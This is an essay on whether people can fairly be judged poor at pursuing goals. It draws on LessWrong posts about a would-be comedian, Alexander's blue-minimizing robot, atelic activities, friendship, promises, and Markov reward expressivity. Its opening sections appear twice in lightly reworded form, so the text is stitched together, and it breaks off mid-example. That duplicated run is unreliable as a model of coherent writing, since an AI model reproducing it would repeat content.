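# Can human goal-directedness be fairly measured? Judging agents by standards they did not adopt

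## What is being claimed when people are said to be poor at pursuing goals?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a machine, organises its behaviour around a goal. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied it in people and have often concluded that people are not very good at it. People are said to announce goals and then neglect them, or to pursue them by much worse methods than others they could easily have found. This claim is hard to assess because it depends on first deciding what a person's goal is, and sometimes someone other than that person has decided it.

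A much-discussed version of the complaint is Anna Salamon's *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about improving reasoning. It replies to *A “Failure to Evaluate Return-on-Time” Fallacy* (2010), by a member who writes as Lionhearted, and takes its main example from that post. A man wants to be the best comedian ever and make his living at it, and to improve he watches re-runs of the television cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Lionhearted allows that he may pick up a gag or learn a little about how jokes work. But he could study good stand-up comedians, read their memoirs, write jokes or, best of all, go to an open-mic night, and he does none of these.

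Lionhearted wondered whether people pursue their goals poorly because they procrastinate or fear success. Salamon thinks the failure needs no special cause. A randomly chosen eight-year-old doesn't have to fear success to fail a calculus test, since most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Most courses of action are likewise poor ways to reach any given goal, and she thinks neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few good ones.

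She grants that people have goals in some limited senses. They tell themselves and others stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that fit those stories, such as "learning math" or "becoming a comedian", and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. But she argues that people "mostly just do things" and lack the habits that would make their goals effective. They do not automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, or how they could tell whether they had achieved it. They are not strongly curious about information that would help, and they don't gather it. They don't try many methods, including unfamiliar ones, while tracking which work, and then put most of their remaining effort into the best. They also don't check that they really want the goal, or arrange their surroundings and company to keep themselves motivated.

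### What the example leaves out

The criticism of the comedian conflates three questions: whether he has the goal of becoming a great comedian, how much his evenings help him reach it, and who decided that his evenings should be judged by it.

Lionhearted settles the first question by stipulating that the man "wants nothing else, it is his purpose." This also settles who chose the standard, since he has no other goal to be judged by. The only question left is whether cartoons are good training for a comedian, and they aren't.

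Lionhearted's example stipulates the man's goal, but as one reader of the post pointed out, we can't look into a real person's mind. If this reader met such a man, the natural explanation would be that he wants to watch television all day and calls it training to avoid admitting it. Another reader disagreed, arguing that anyone who just wanted television could find something more entertaining than *Garfield*, so the man must have convinced himself that it helps. His evenings would look the same whether he was getting what he wanted and lying about it, or sincerely pursuing his stated goal and doing it hopelessly badly.

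Suppose that he does want to be a comedian, but also likes the cartoon and watches it with his brother after work. The evening is still poor training, but it may be a good evening. Whether he is pursuing his goals badly depends on how much of one he would give up for the other, and nobody has asked him that. A commenter on Salamon's post observed that people rarely aim to have something no matter what, because there is a limit to what they will give up for it.

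Which evening comes out better depends on how much weight he gives progress, as some invented numbers show. Suppose he rates each evening out of ten for progress and for enjoyment, giving the cartoon 1 and 8 and the open-mic night 9 and 3. Let *w* be the weight he puts on progress, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *w* the weight on enjoyment. The cartoon is then worth *w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 7*w*, and the open-mic night 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*. The cartoon scores higher whenever *w* is below 5/13, or about 0.38. Lionhearted's "nothing else" sets *w* at 1, where the cartoon scores 1 and the open-mic night 9.

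The same ambiguity appears in a recent restatement of Salamon's argument. In *humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition* (2026), Chris Lakin asks why people who say they want to "get fit" keep to activities that maximise fun and company. Lakin's best guess is that they are optimising for other things. That explanation could equally serve as a defence of them. If they want fun and company and get both, they are pursuing their goals rather well and have only mislabelled them.

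Even with the goal fixed, a person can pursue it "badly" in different ways, and another commenter on Salamon's post distinguished three. The comedian may have weighed his options and chosen wrongly. He may have started on the cartoons and never stopped to ask whether they were helping. Or he may know that the open-mic night would be better but be too frightened to go. His act suffers equally in each case, but advice about gathering information would help him only if he had misjudged his options, or perhaps if he had never stopped to think.

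Lionhearted also gives a business example, recalled from a talk. The software company Omniture had two people selling to businesses and sixty selling to consumers. When its founder, Josh James, realised that 90% of the revenue came from businesses, he moved 58 of the sixty to business sales. The questions are easy to answer here because the company's goal was revenue, which can be measured, and James both judged its performance and ran it. Nobody keeps comparable records of the comedian's progress, and it isn't obvious what they would include.

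### Aims, goals and standards

Here, an *aim* is anything a person acts for or out of, whether or not it describes an outcome. Loyalty to a friend and getting the roof mended are both aims. A *goal* is an aim stated as an outcome, so that one can say whether, or how far, the person achieved it. "Perform a paid set by June" is a goal, but "be funny" would first have to be restated as an outcome, and some aims may be impossible to restate that way. A *standard* is the rule or goal by which someone scores behaviour as better or worse.

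A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. The weighted scores above are a small example. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "When the cartoon is on, watch it" is part of the comedian's policy. We can describe a policy without referring to what the agent wants, and we can't tell from a utility function alone what anyone will do. Calling someone poor at pursuing goals means that their policy scores lower on some utility function than another policy that was open to them. The judgment therefore depends on which utility function is used and where it came from.

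A *stated goal* is one that the agent reports having. An *assigned goal* is one that an experimenter, designer or user sets for the agent. An *inferred goal* is one that an observer attributes to the agent to explain its behaviour. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) includes all three in one thought experiment. The robot's entire program is to roll forward, scan the scene with a camera, and fire a laser at anything whose blue reading passes a threshold. An observer would infer that its goal is to destroy blue objects. Its makers, perhaps the US Department of Homeland Security, may have assigned it the goal of attacking terrorists in blue uniforms. If the robot also had a separate module with human-level intelligence, which could learn about the robot only by watching it, that module might say that its goal was to rid the world of blue.

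In a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, this robot shoots the hologram, without effect, every time it enters and never touches the projector. It fails badly at the inferred goal but not at the assigned one, since there are no terrorists in the room. Alexander has the robot consult several thinkers, including Salamon, who tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and that it must learn techniques for keeping its focus. Her advice takes the goal for granted, whereas Alexander thinks the mistake began with calling the robot a blue-minimiser at all. He argues that it is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that the purpose belonged to the Department.

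People differ somewhat from the robot. As one reader of Alexander's post replied, we can ask people what they want, and they can think about it before answering, so we aren't limited to watching what they do on autopilot. This is a reason to take stated goals seriously, but it doesn't show that a person's stated goals are the right measure of everything they do.

An *adopted standard* is one the agent accepts as applying to what it is doing. An *imposed standard* is one the evaluator applies without the agent having accepted it. Either kind of standard can accompany a stated goal or an assigned one. A student can take up a set exercise wholeheartedly, and the comedian can sincerely say that he wants to be great without ever having accepted that his Tuesday evenings should be judged by that goal. Some of Lionhearted's readers described a gap between imposed and adopted standards in their own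 lives. One defended daydreaming through lessons because a student may need to attend to get the credential, while getting little from the class. A teacher who judges that student on learning is using a standard the student never adopted. Another reader said they had no goals they were working towards, and so weren't bothered by wasting time.

### By their own lights

Salamon's defenders can accept all of this and still argue that people are poor at pursuing goals, because many of her examples seem to need no imposed standard. She asks why people go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and why people who type for hours a day still use two fingers. It is hard to think of a rival value that the two-finger typist is serving. The typist would like to type faster, would probably say so, and has never got round to using a typing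 tutor programme.

Asked by a reader for a personal example, Lionhearted gives an even better one: commenting on a technology news site instead of writing a second book. Lionhearted says the book was both the larger contribution and much more enjoyable. Commenting therefore scores lower for both progress and enjoyment, so no value of *w* makes it the better choice. I take this to be Salamon's point in saying that people fail to choose the actions that would work for their claimed goals "or for any other goals". Attributing a more charitable goal to them would not justify their choices.

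## What is being claimed when people are said to be poor at pursuing goals?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent (anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a machine) organises its behaviour around a goal. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied it in people and often concluded that people are not very good at it, because they announce goals and then neglect them, or work towards them in much worse ways than others they could easily have found. This conclusion is harder to assess than it looks, because judging how well someone pursues a goal requires first settling what the goal is, and the person being judged is not always the one who settles it.

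Anna Salamon makes a much-discussed version of the complaint in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about improving reasoning. She was replying to *A “Failure to Evaluate Return-on-Time” Fallacy* (2010), by a member who writes as Lionhearted, and took her main example from it. A man wants to be the best comedian ever and to make his living at it. To improve, he watches re-runs of the television cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Lionhearted allows that he may pick up a gag or learn a little about how jokes work. But he could study good stand-up comedians, read their memoirs, write jokes or, best of all, go to an open-mic night, and he does none of these.

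Lionhearted wondered whether people pursue their goals poorly because of procrastination or fear of success. Salamon thinks no special cause is needed. A randomly chosen eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones; we need not suppose the child fears success. Similarly, most courses of action are poor ways to reach any given goal, and in her view neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few good ones.

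She grants that people have goals in some limited senses. They tell themselves and others stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that fit those stories, such as "learning math" or "becoming a comedian", and sometimes even feel glad or disappointed at the result. But she thinks they lack the habits that would make these goals effective, and instead "mostly just do things". They do not automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, or how they could tell whether they had achieved it. They are not strongly curious about information that would help, and they don't gather it. They don't try many methods, including unfamiliar ones, while tracking which work, and then put most of their remaining effort into the best. Nor do they check that the goal is one they really want, or arrange their surroundings and company to keep themselves motivated.

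### What the example leaves out

The criticism of the comedian combines three questions: whether he has the goal of becoming a great comedian, how well his evenings serve that goal, and who decided that his evenings should be judged by it.

Lionhearted settles the first question by stipulating that the man has only one goal: "He wants nothing else, it is his purpose." This also settles who chose the standard, because he has no other goal to be judged by. The only question left is whether cartoons are good training for a comedian, and they aren't.

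One reader of Lionhearted's post pointed out that we can look into the man's mind only in the example, where his goal is stipulated. If this reader met such a man, the natural explanation would be that he wants to watch television all day and calls it training to avoid admitting it. Another reader disagreed, arguing that anyone who just wanted television could find something more entertaining than *Garfield*, so the man must have talked himself into believing that it helps. He would spend his evenings the same way whether he was getting what he wanted and fibbing about it, or was sincere about his goal but hopeless at pursuing it.

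Now suppose that he does want to be a comedian, but also likes the cartoon and watches it with his brother after work. The evening is still poor training, but it may be a good way to spend his time. Whether he is pursuing his goals badly depends on how much progress in comedy he would give up for evenings like this, and nobody has asked him. A commenter on Salamon's post observed that there is usually a limit to what people will give up for a goal.

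Which evening is better for him depends on how much weight he gives progress relative to enjoyment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he rates the cartoon 1 out of ten for progress and 8 for enjoyment, and the open-mic night 9 and 3. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight he puts on progress, and 1 − *w* the weight he puts on enjoyment. The cartoon is then worth *w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 7*w*, and the open-mic night 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*. The cartoon scores higher whenever *w* is below 5/13, or about 0.38. Lionhearted's "nothing else" sets *w* at 1, where the cartoon scores 1 and the open-mic night 9.

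The same ambiguity appears in a recent restatement of Salamon's argument. In *humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition* (2026), Chris Lakin asks why people who say they want to "get fit" keep to activities that maximise fun and company. Lakin's best guess is that they are optimising for other things. That could just as well count in their favour. If they want fun and company, and get both, they are pursuing their goals rather well and have only misdescribed them.

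Even with the goal fixed, someone can pursue it badly in different ways, and another commenter on Salamon's post distinguished three. The comedian may have weighed his options and chosen wrongly. He may have started on the cartoons and never stopped to ask whether they were helping. Or he may know that the open-mic night would be better but be too frightened to go. His act suffers in all three cases, but better information about how comedians learn would not help him if the problem is fear.

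Lionhearted also gives a business example, recalled from a talk. Omniture had two people working on sales to businesses and sixty on sales to consumers. When its founder, Josh James, realised that 90% of the revenue came from businesses, he moved 58 of the sixty to business sales. This case is easier to judge than the comedian's, because a company wants revenue, revenue is easy to count, and James was judging the company he ran. Nobody records what the comedian's evenings achieve, and it isn't obvious what they would measure.

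### Aims, goals and standards

An *aim* is anything a person acts for or out of, whether or not it describes an outcome. Loyalty to a friend is an aim, and so is getting the roof mended. A *goal* is an aim stated as an outcome, so that one can tell whether, or how far, the person achieved it. "Perform a paid set by June" is a goal, but "Be funny" would first have to be restated as an outcome, and some aims may be impossible to restate this way. A *standard* is a rule or goal that someone uses to score behaviour as better or worse.

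A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. The weighted scores above are a simple example. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "When the cartoon is on, watch it" is part of the comedian's policy. A policy can be described without mentioning what the agent wants, and a utility function alone doesn't determine what the agent will do. To call someone a poor pursuer of goals is to claim that their policy scores lower, by some utility function, than another policy that was open to them. How to assess that claim depends on which utility function is used and where it came from.

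A *stated goal* is one that the agent reports having. An *assigned goal* is one that an experimenter, designer or user sets for the agent. An *inferred goal* is one that an observer attributes to the agent to explain its behaviour. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a thought experiment that contains all three. A robot does nothing but roll forward, scan the scene with a camera, and fire a laser at anything whose blue reading passes a threshold. An observer would infer that its goal is to destroy blue objects. Its makers, perhaps the US Department of Homeland Security, may have assigned it the goal of attacking terrorists in blue uniforms. If the robot also had a side module with human-level intelligence, which could learn about the robot only by watching it, that intelligence might say its goal was to rid the world of blue.

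Every time this robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it shoots the hologram, without effect, and never touches the projector. It fails badly at the inferred goal of minimising blue, but not much has gone wrong by the assigned goal, since there are no terrorists in the room. Alexander jokingly has the robot consult several thinkers, including Salamon, who tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and that it must learn techniques for keeping its focus. Her advice assumes that the robot has the inferred goal. Alexander himself thinks the mistake was to call it a blue-minimiser in the first place, because it executes behaviours and maximises nothing, and the purpose belonged to the Department.

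People differ somewhat from the robot. As one reader of Alexander's post replied, we can do more than watch what humans do on autopilot, because we can also ask them what they want, and they can think before answering. This is a good reason to take stated goals seriously, but those goals aren't necessarily the right measure of everything a person does.

An *adopted standard* is one the agent accepts as applying to what it is doing. An *imposed standard* is one the evaluator applies without the agent having accepted it. An assigned goal can come with an adopted standard, as when a student takes up a set exercise wholeheartedly. A stated goal can also come with an imposed one, since the comedian can sincerely say that he wants to be great without ever having accepted this as the standard for how he spends his Tuesday evenings. Some of Lionhearted's readers described such gaps in their own lives.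 One defended daydreaming through lessons because a student may need the credential, and therefore have to attend, while getting little from the class. A teacher who scores that student on learning is using a standard the student never adopted. Another reader said that they had no goals they were working towards, and so weren't bothered by wasting time.

### By their own lights

Salamon's defenders can accept all of this and still argue that people pursue goals poorly, because many of her examples seem to need no imposed standard. She asks why people go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and why people who type for hours a day keep using two fingers. It is hard to think of a rival value that two-finger typing serves. Most such typists would presumably like to type faster, and would say so if asked, but have never got round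 to trying a typing tutor.

Lionhearted gave an even better example when a reader asked for a personal one: posting unimportant comments on a technology news site instead of writing a second book. Lionhearted said the book would have been both a larger contribution and much more enjoyable. An option that scores lower on both progress and enjoyment has a lower total score at every value of *w*. Salamon's claim is similarly broad. She says that people fail to choose actions that would serve their claimed goals, and that the actions they do choose would not serve any other goals effectively either, so judging them by a more charitable goal would not change the verdict.

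Salamon's *Urges vs. Goals* (2012), revised with help from LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, partly answers the suspicion that the comedian never really wanted to be a comedian. Salamon separates urges, which are concrete emotional pulls such as the desire for a cup of cocoa on the table, from goals, which are the things people tell themselves they are aiming at (stated goals, in the vocabulary above). Her example is Joe, who studies long hours and prides himself on his drive, but spends much of that time doodling or looking out of the window, and never read the link someone sent him about which degrees lead to the highest earnings. The connection between goal and action is weak, but Joe may still care about his goal. Salamon argues that people are as bad at looking into hospitals for their own health as for their parents', and that this hardly shows they don't care about staying alive,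 since they would run from a tiger.

This seems right but incomplete. Salamon also describes Sheila, who insists that she wants a job, isn't trying very hard to get one, and is living on loans from her friends. Salamon reads Sheila's stated goal as partly for her friends' benefit. Joe and Sheila look much alike from the outside. To tell them apart, an observer has to judge why they say what they say, and could easily get that wrong.

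The claim that people fail by their own standards also depends on the prediction that, if shown a better route, they would agree that they should have taken it. Salamon's own guess casts doubt on this. She thinks that perhaps 5% of the population has enough abstract reasoning skill to understand that the habits on her list would be useful, even once someone points it out. If so, most people could not give the agreement that is supposed to support the claim. A commenter on her post put the share who would understand and agree at 95% or more. Neither figure was measured. The closest the discussion came to a measurement was a street poll that asked five American adults what a sphere is, which three of them knew.

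### A life marked as a project

Salamon also says in that post that "rational" should partly mean having goals, in a much more pervasive sense than the limited senses in which she grants that people have them. Her critics can fairly challenge this claim, because it is a proposal about how to live, and someone may decline it without failing at anything they set out to do.

The proposal is old. The philosopher Joe Mintoff finds in Aristotle the view that a good life depends on organising one's existence around a plan, and counts it as an opinion that ancients and moderns share. The best-known modern version is John Rawls's. The philosopher Charles Larmore rejects Rawls's theory of the good because, according to a review of *The Autonomy of Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that many important goods take us by surprise. If he is right, a person who scored every evening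 against goals fixed in advance would leave out some of the best things that happened. Holmer Steinfath (2023), in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*, criticises the related picture of the future as a realm that we can plan and shape in light of our ends. *A fresh approach to life plans* (2016) argues that a life is a string of experiences, projects and accidents, that people make limited decisions about particular matters as they arise, and that it is inapt to ask them for a rational plan of the whole. On this view, the most one should expect is a general sense of direction. Nautilus' *Don’t Treat Your Life as a Project* criticises the related habit of seeing one's life as a narrative journey.

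On this view, the evaluator openly marks down the comedian's evenings, but only after assuming, without saying so, that they were working time for a comedy career. He may never have agreed to that. Salamon raises similar questions about much of ordinary life, asking, for instance, why people spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without tracking which of their usual pastimes they actually enjoy. A reader could take this as friendly advice, since a person who wants enjoyment might well get more of it that way, or as an unrequested assessment of how efficiently people use their Saturdays.

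The audit may also count effort unfairly. A commenter on Salamon's post argued that people leave much of their reasoning to those around them. They take a degree because others esteem it, or trust a bungee rope because an enthusiastic friend has jumped twenty times, and this usually takes less effort than investigating for themselves. Someone who runs no tests of their own may be relying on many tests run by other people. The reply in the thread was that social advice changes slowly while pay and useful skills change fast, so a little private research would still leave most of the forum's readers much better off. That is plausible for salaries, but it is less clear what research would settle for a man deciding whether to spend the evening with his brother.

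People may also be harmed by accepting a standard because others expect it. *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, another LessWrong post, is by someone who declines to organise their life around terminal goals, meaning things wanted for their own sake from which all one's other goals are supposed to follow. The writer is "okay the way I am" and doesn't mind others having terminal goals, but fears that some readers will try to force their minds to work this way and break whatever was motivating them before. If that happened, the evaluation would have weakened the goal pursuit it was meant to improve.

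Neither side's argument fits everyone. The critics' argument applies poorly to a man who says he wants to be a comedian, is miserable about his lack of progress, and watches the cartoon anyway, while Salamon's applies poorly to someone who never wanted to be a comedian and is enjoying the show. A harder case is a man who says, when asked, that he would love to be a great comedian, but has never thought about his evenings in terms of that goal. Suppose someone puts a list of open-mic nights next to his television guide. Salamon's side expects him to agree with the implied criticism, and the other side expects him to ask what business it is of theirs. Even if he agrees, he might be recognising a standard he already held, or he might have just adopted one from the person showing him the list.

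## Which human aims can be stated as goals?

Both sides of the argument about the comedian assume he could state what he wants as an outcome, such as becoming a great comedian or having a pleasant evening. Many ordinary aims are harder to state that way. Someone who goes for a walk or visits a friend in hospital has a purpose, but it isn't obvious what result would count as success, and an evaluator needs such a result to score the person.

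### Walks, friends and broken-down cars

The simplest cases are activities with no end point. In *The Midlife Crisis*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014) calls an activity *telic* if it aims at a point where it will be finished, and *atelic* if it doesn't. Walking home is telic, because it is over when you get home. Going for a walk is atelic, and so are spending time with friends, studying philosophy and living a decent life. You can stop these activities but not complete them. The distinction doesn't depend on difficulty. Setiya counts squaring the circle as telic, although it is impossible, because the attempt aims at a finished construction.

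Nobody can be 60% of the way through going for a walk. An evaluator could count minutes or miles instead, but the walker may not care about either.

The same behaviour can be telic or atelic depending on why people do it. Setiya imagines friends building a matchstick model of Forbes Field, a baseball ground. If they meet to build the model and it collapses, they have failed. If they are building it to spend time together, they have already had what they wanted and may be happy to start again.

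Setiya argues that people need some atelic ends, meaning ends that cannot be completed. Those who care mainly about projects spend their lives finishing the things that give them purpose, as if they were to "make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". His main example is John Stuart Mill, who asked himself whether he would be happy if all his aims were realised, and found that he would not. If Setiya is right, Mill could have achieved every goal he stated and still lacked something. One could reply that Mill had only left a goal off his list, as people often do.

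Friendship raises a different problem. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued in 1981 that acting out of friendship is not acting for the sake of any end. *The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship* (Hildebrand, 2025) quotes and disputes his argument. Suppose you visit a sick friend to preserve the friendship. You could have that goal without feeling any concern for the friend. In Stocker's view, a friendly visit comes from liking and concern rather than aiming to produce them.

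Hildebrand thinks this standard is too high for ordinary friendships. Someone who has just moved to a new city goes to social events with the goal of making friends. Someone whose affection has temporarily faded may visit a sick friend for the sake of the friendship, expecting the affection to return. Hildebrand counts such visits as acts of friendship, and adds that acting for the friend's sake is already acting for an end. This seems right about most people's friendships. But he agrees with Stocker that friendship is not primarily goal-oriented, which is enough to make it hard to measure. Counting visits would give the same score to someone who came out of fondness and someone who was keeping up a useful contact.

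Some actions seem to have no further purpose, even for the person doing them. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) discusses examples from Rosalind Hursthouse (1991), including kicking a door out of anger, jumping up and down for joy, and covering one's face in the dark out of shame. Hursthouse calls most actions like these *arational*. The agent does them intentionally and would not have done them without the emotion, but doesn't believe they are a means to anything.

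It would be odd to tell a man who is kicking his broken-down car that kicking it is an inefficient way to start it. Bennett (2021), in *The Problem of Expressive Action*, allows that the man might be trying to release tension, just as a parent might ruffle a daughter's hair to let her know she is loved, but thinks such cases are not the most common. On Bennett's account, an expressive action is its own end, and people choose it to do justice to a situation rather than to change it.

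People can still criticise such actions, so an action can be held to a standard without having a goal. When Achilles drags Hector's body around the walls of Troy out of grief for Patroclus, we can be appalled without thinking that this was a poor way to bring Patroclus back. Scarantino and Nielsen, however, doubt that the examples form a single kind. They think some are in fact aimed at the goal of the emotion behind them, while others resemble what animals do when their motives are thwarted. An evaluator would need to know which kind an action was before calling it ineffective.

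### Games, promises and music lessons

Games have about as clear a goal as anything people do, but winning may still be the wrong standard for judging the players. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) distinguishes achievement play, in which people play to win, from striving play, in which they take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. He imagines that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. A player who wanted to win should accept, but Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and spoil them.

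This choice would look bad to someone checking Nguyen against Salamon's list of strategic habits, because he would be turning down a free and effective way to win more often. Yet during a match he has to try wholeheartedly to win, or he won't enjoy it.

Nguyen's other evidence comes from what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if you try to win and most fun when you fail. In one of them, everyone wears a paper bag on their head and stumbles about trying to pull off the other players' bags. The last person wearing one wins, and the best part is watching how long that person takes to notice. The philosopher Camp points out that people often adopt ends they could easily drop, as when they take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. Scoring knitters on their scarves, much like scoring Nguyen on his wins, would not measure whether they got what they wanted from the activity.

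A single promise, such as returning a book by Friday, is easy to state as a goal, but a general commitment to keeping promises is harder, for another reason. Suppose Ana could break one promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. If her goal is that people break as few promises as possible, she should break it. Many people who care about promises would refuse, and would see their refusal as part of caring about them. Philosophers call such a prohibition a *constraint*, meaning that it forbids an act even when doing it would prevent several other people from doing the same thing. Liberman's *Consequentialism and Promises* describes a long-standing worry that theories based on outcomes cannot explain why people should keep promises when breaking them would have better results overall.

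Ana could change her goal to breaking as few promises *herself* as possible. But then she should break one today if that would save her from breaking two next month, and she may not accept that either. As Hammerton observes, several logically distinct rules can produce the same constraint, so an observer can't tell from Ana's refusal in the first case which rule she is following.

Sometimes people can't yet say what they are aiming at, because they are trying to learn to value it. In a 2018 Conversations with Tyler podcast interview, *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)*, the philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of someone who takes a music appreciation class in order to care more about classical music. The best reason for taking the class is the value of the music, but the student doesn't yet see that value. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) introduces the term *proleptic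 reason* for the kind of reason such a student acts on. The student knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Callard distinguishes learning to value something new from the more familiar progress of overcoming weakness of will to live up to values one already has. Her *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* argues that a liberal arts education is a typical case of learning to value something new.

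A student taking a music class might write down "appreciate classical music" as her goal, but she can't say in advance how she would recognise success, since learning to recognise it is much of what she is in the class for. Her exam mark may not show whether she has succeeded, because a classmate who only wants the credit may get the same mark. And if she ends up loving jazz and finding Brahms dull, she has failed at the goal she wrote down, although she may well think the class was a success.

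On another view, only some people ever form one overarching goal. On this view, someone has a *life goal* if they want an objective for its own sake and have managed to adopt an optimising attitude towards it. They guard the objective against change, look for more efficient ways to pursue it, and don't confine it to one role or to working hours. Other people have looser *life plans*. A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives on the ward without ever asking whether another job, or a donation, would save more. Calling her bad at saving lives for that reason judges her by a much wider goal than the one she has.

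On this view, even a life goal need not be an outcome. Achilles, again, joins any battle without hesitating. That makes little sense if he is trying to maximise his fame, because he might die before anyone has heard of him. It makes more sense if he is trying to live up to an image of the bravest warrior, who would not stop to calculate the risk.

### Rewriting the aim as an outcome

The natural reply is that anyone can turn these aims into goals by describing the outcomes more fully. The walker wants the outcome in which she is out walking, and the hospital visitor wants the outcome in which he acted as a friend. Moral philosophers call a similar move *consequentialising*. They build whatever a rival moral theory treats as relevant to right action into a ranking of outcomes, so that the acts the theory approves of have the best outcomes.

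Ana's promise can be stated as a goal if we rank outcomes from her point of view at the moment of choice, and place her breaking a promise now below any number of broken promises by other people or by her later self. On this ranking, keeping the promise has the best outcome. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* argues that an outcome-based theory of this general kind accommodates constraints more plausibly than the standard alternative does. Hurka's *Value and Friendship* (2006) defends a goal-based view of friendship against T. M. Scanlon, who denies that promoting a value is always the right way to respond to it. Hurka points out that the goal-based view is only about values, so it can allow separate constraints that sometimes make it wrong to do what has the best consequences.

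Other philosophers think the method has limits. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that it fails even for standard theories such as Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the complaint that the rewritten theories are gimmicky.

Even if the rewriting succeeds and the new ranking agrees with the person's choices every time, it may be no use for judging how well they pursue goals, because that judgment needs a gap between what they do and what they achieve. The philosopher Michael Smith's reply to Hursthouse removes this gap. One of her examples is a man who rolls around in his dead wife's clothes out of grief. According to Smith, the man desires to roll around in the clothes and believes that he can do so just by doing what he is doing. Smith may be right, but it is hard to see how the man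 could fail to satisfy this desire or satisfy it badly. Scarantino and Nielsen report that Smith himself admits this account gives "very little illumination" until one adds that the man is grieving.

If the visitor's goal really were to bring about the outcome in which he acted as a friend, he would be thinking about his own record, and the friend he was visiting might reasonably feel used. An evaluator could describe his goal this way even if he never thought of it in those terms, but would then have to find out why he came, which was the original problem.

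Aims in games lose less when they are rewritten as goals. "Have close and absorbing matches" is a good description of what Nguyen wants from racquetball, and it explains why he would refuse the lessons. He can't aim at it directly during a rally, but an evaluator can use it to judge a whole season. The music student's aim is harder to state. The best she could write down is something like "care about whatever I come to hear in this music", and she can't fill in the details until later.

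How much the rewriting loses therefore depends on whether the person could still fail at the new goal. Nguyen could fail by choosing an opponent much too good for him. If outcomes are described in enough detail, though, any behaviour maximises some utility function, and a person whose goal is defined by that function cannot fail.

### Rewards instead of end states

Computer scientists have studied a more precise version of the question. In reinforcement learning, a method of training agents by trial and error, the agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated, holds that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Designers often count later rewards for less, so that the total is

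r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

Rewards can express more aims than a list of end states can. For example, a reward for each minute spent walking can express the aim of taking a walk with no destination.

Bowling, Martin, Abel and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences. They considered preferences over possible histories, including gambles between them, and proved that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. (The discount factor may vary from step to step.) Four of the conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility:

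- The person can compare any two options.
- If they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- If they prefer X to Y, they still do when someone mixes the same chance of a third option into both.
- If they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to them as Y.

Some of the aims above break these conditions. The music student may be unable to compare a life with classical music to a life without it. A person who would not accept even a tiny chance of breaking a promise for some small convenience violates the fourth condition, because no gamble that risks breaking the promise is as good to them as keeping it and doing without the convenience.

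The fifth condition concerns time. Take someone who doesn't discount the future, and offer her two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads means that she spends a year learning Italian and then moves to Rome, and tails means that she moves straight to Oslo. In the second, heads means a year of Italian and then Oslo, and tails means straight to Rome. Both gambles give her the same chance of the Italian and the same chance of each city, so the condition requires her to be indifferent between them. Most people would prefer the first, since Italian is more use in Rome. She can meet the condition by treating "Rome, speaking Italian" and "Rome, not speaking Italian" as different futures, but then the state has to include which languages she speaks. (With discounting, the odds in the gambles change but the idea is the same.)

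*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) starts with tasks instead of conditions on preferences. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of events that policies lead to. The paper shows that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward captures. It also gives efficient procedures for constructing a suitable reward in a finite environment when one exists.

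Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, found further limits. A single reward can trade off two objectives at a fixed rate, as the weights on the comedian's evenings did. It generally can't represent a person who judges her life by whichever of her work and her friendships is going worse, or someone who starts with one reward and is risk-averse about its total. Some people also care about what they *could* do. A woman may want always to be able to go home, whether or not she ever goes, and writing a reward for this requires already knowing which states have a way back.

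### Two cities

Even an ordinary aim can be hard to state as a Markov reward. Suppose Maria would be content to settle in city A or city B but doesn't want to keep switching between them. The state is the city she lives in now, and each year she chooses where to live next. The reward should make "always choose A" and "always choose B" tie for best, whichever city she starts in, and make it worse to keep switching.

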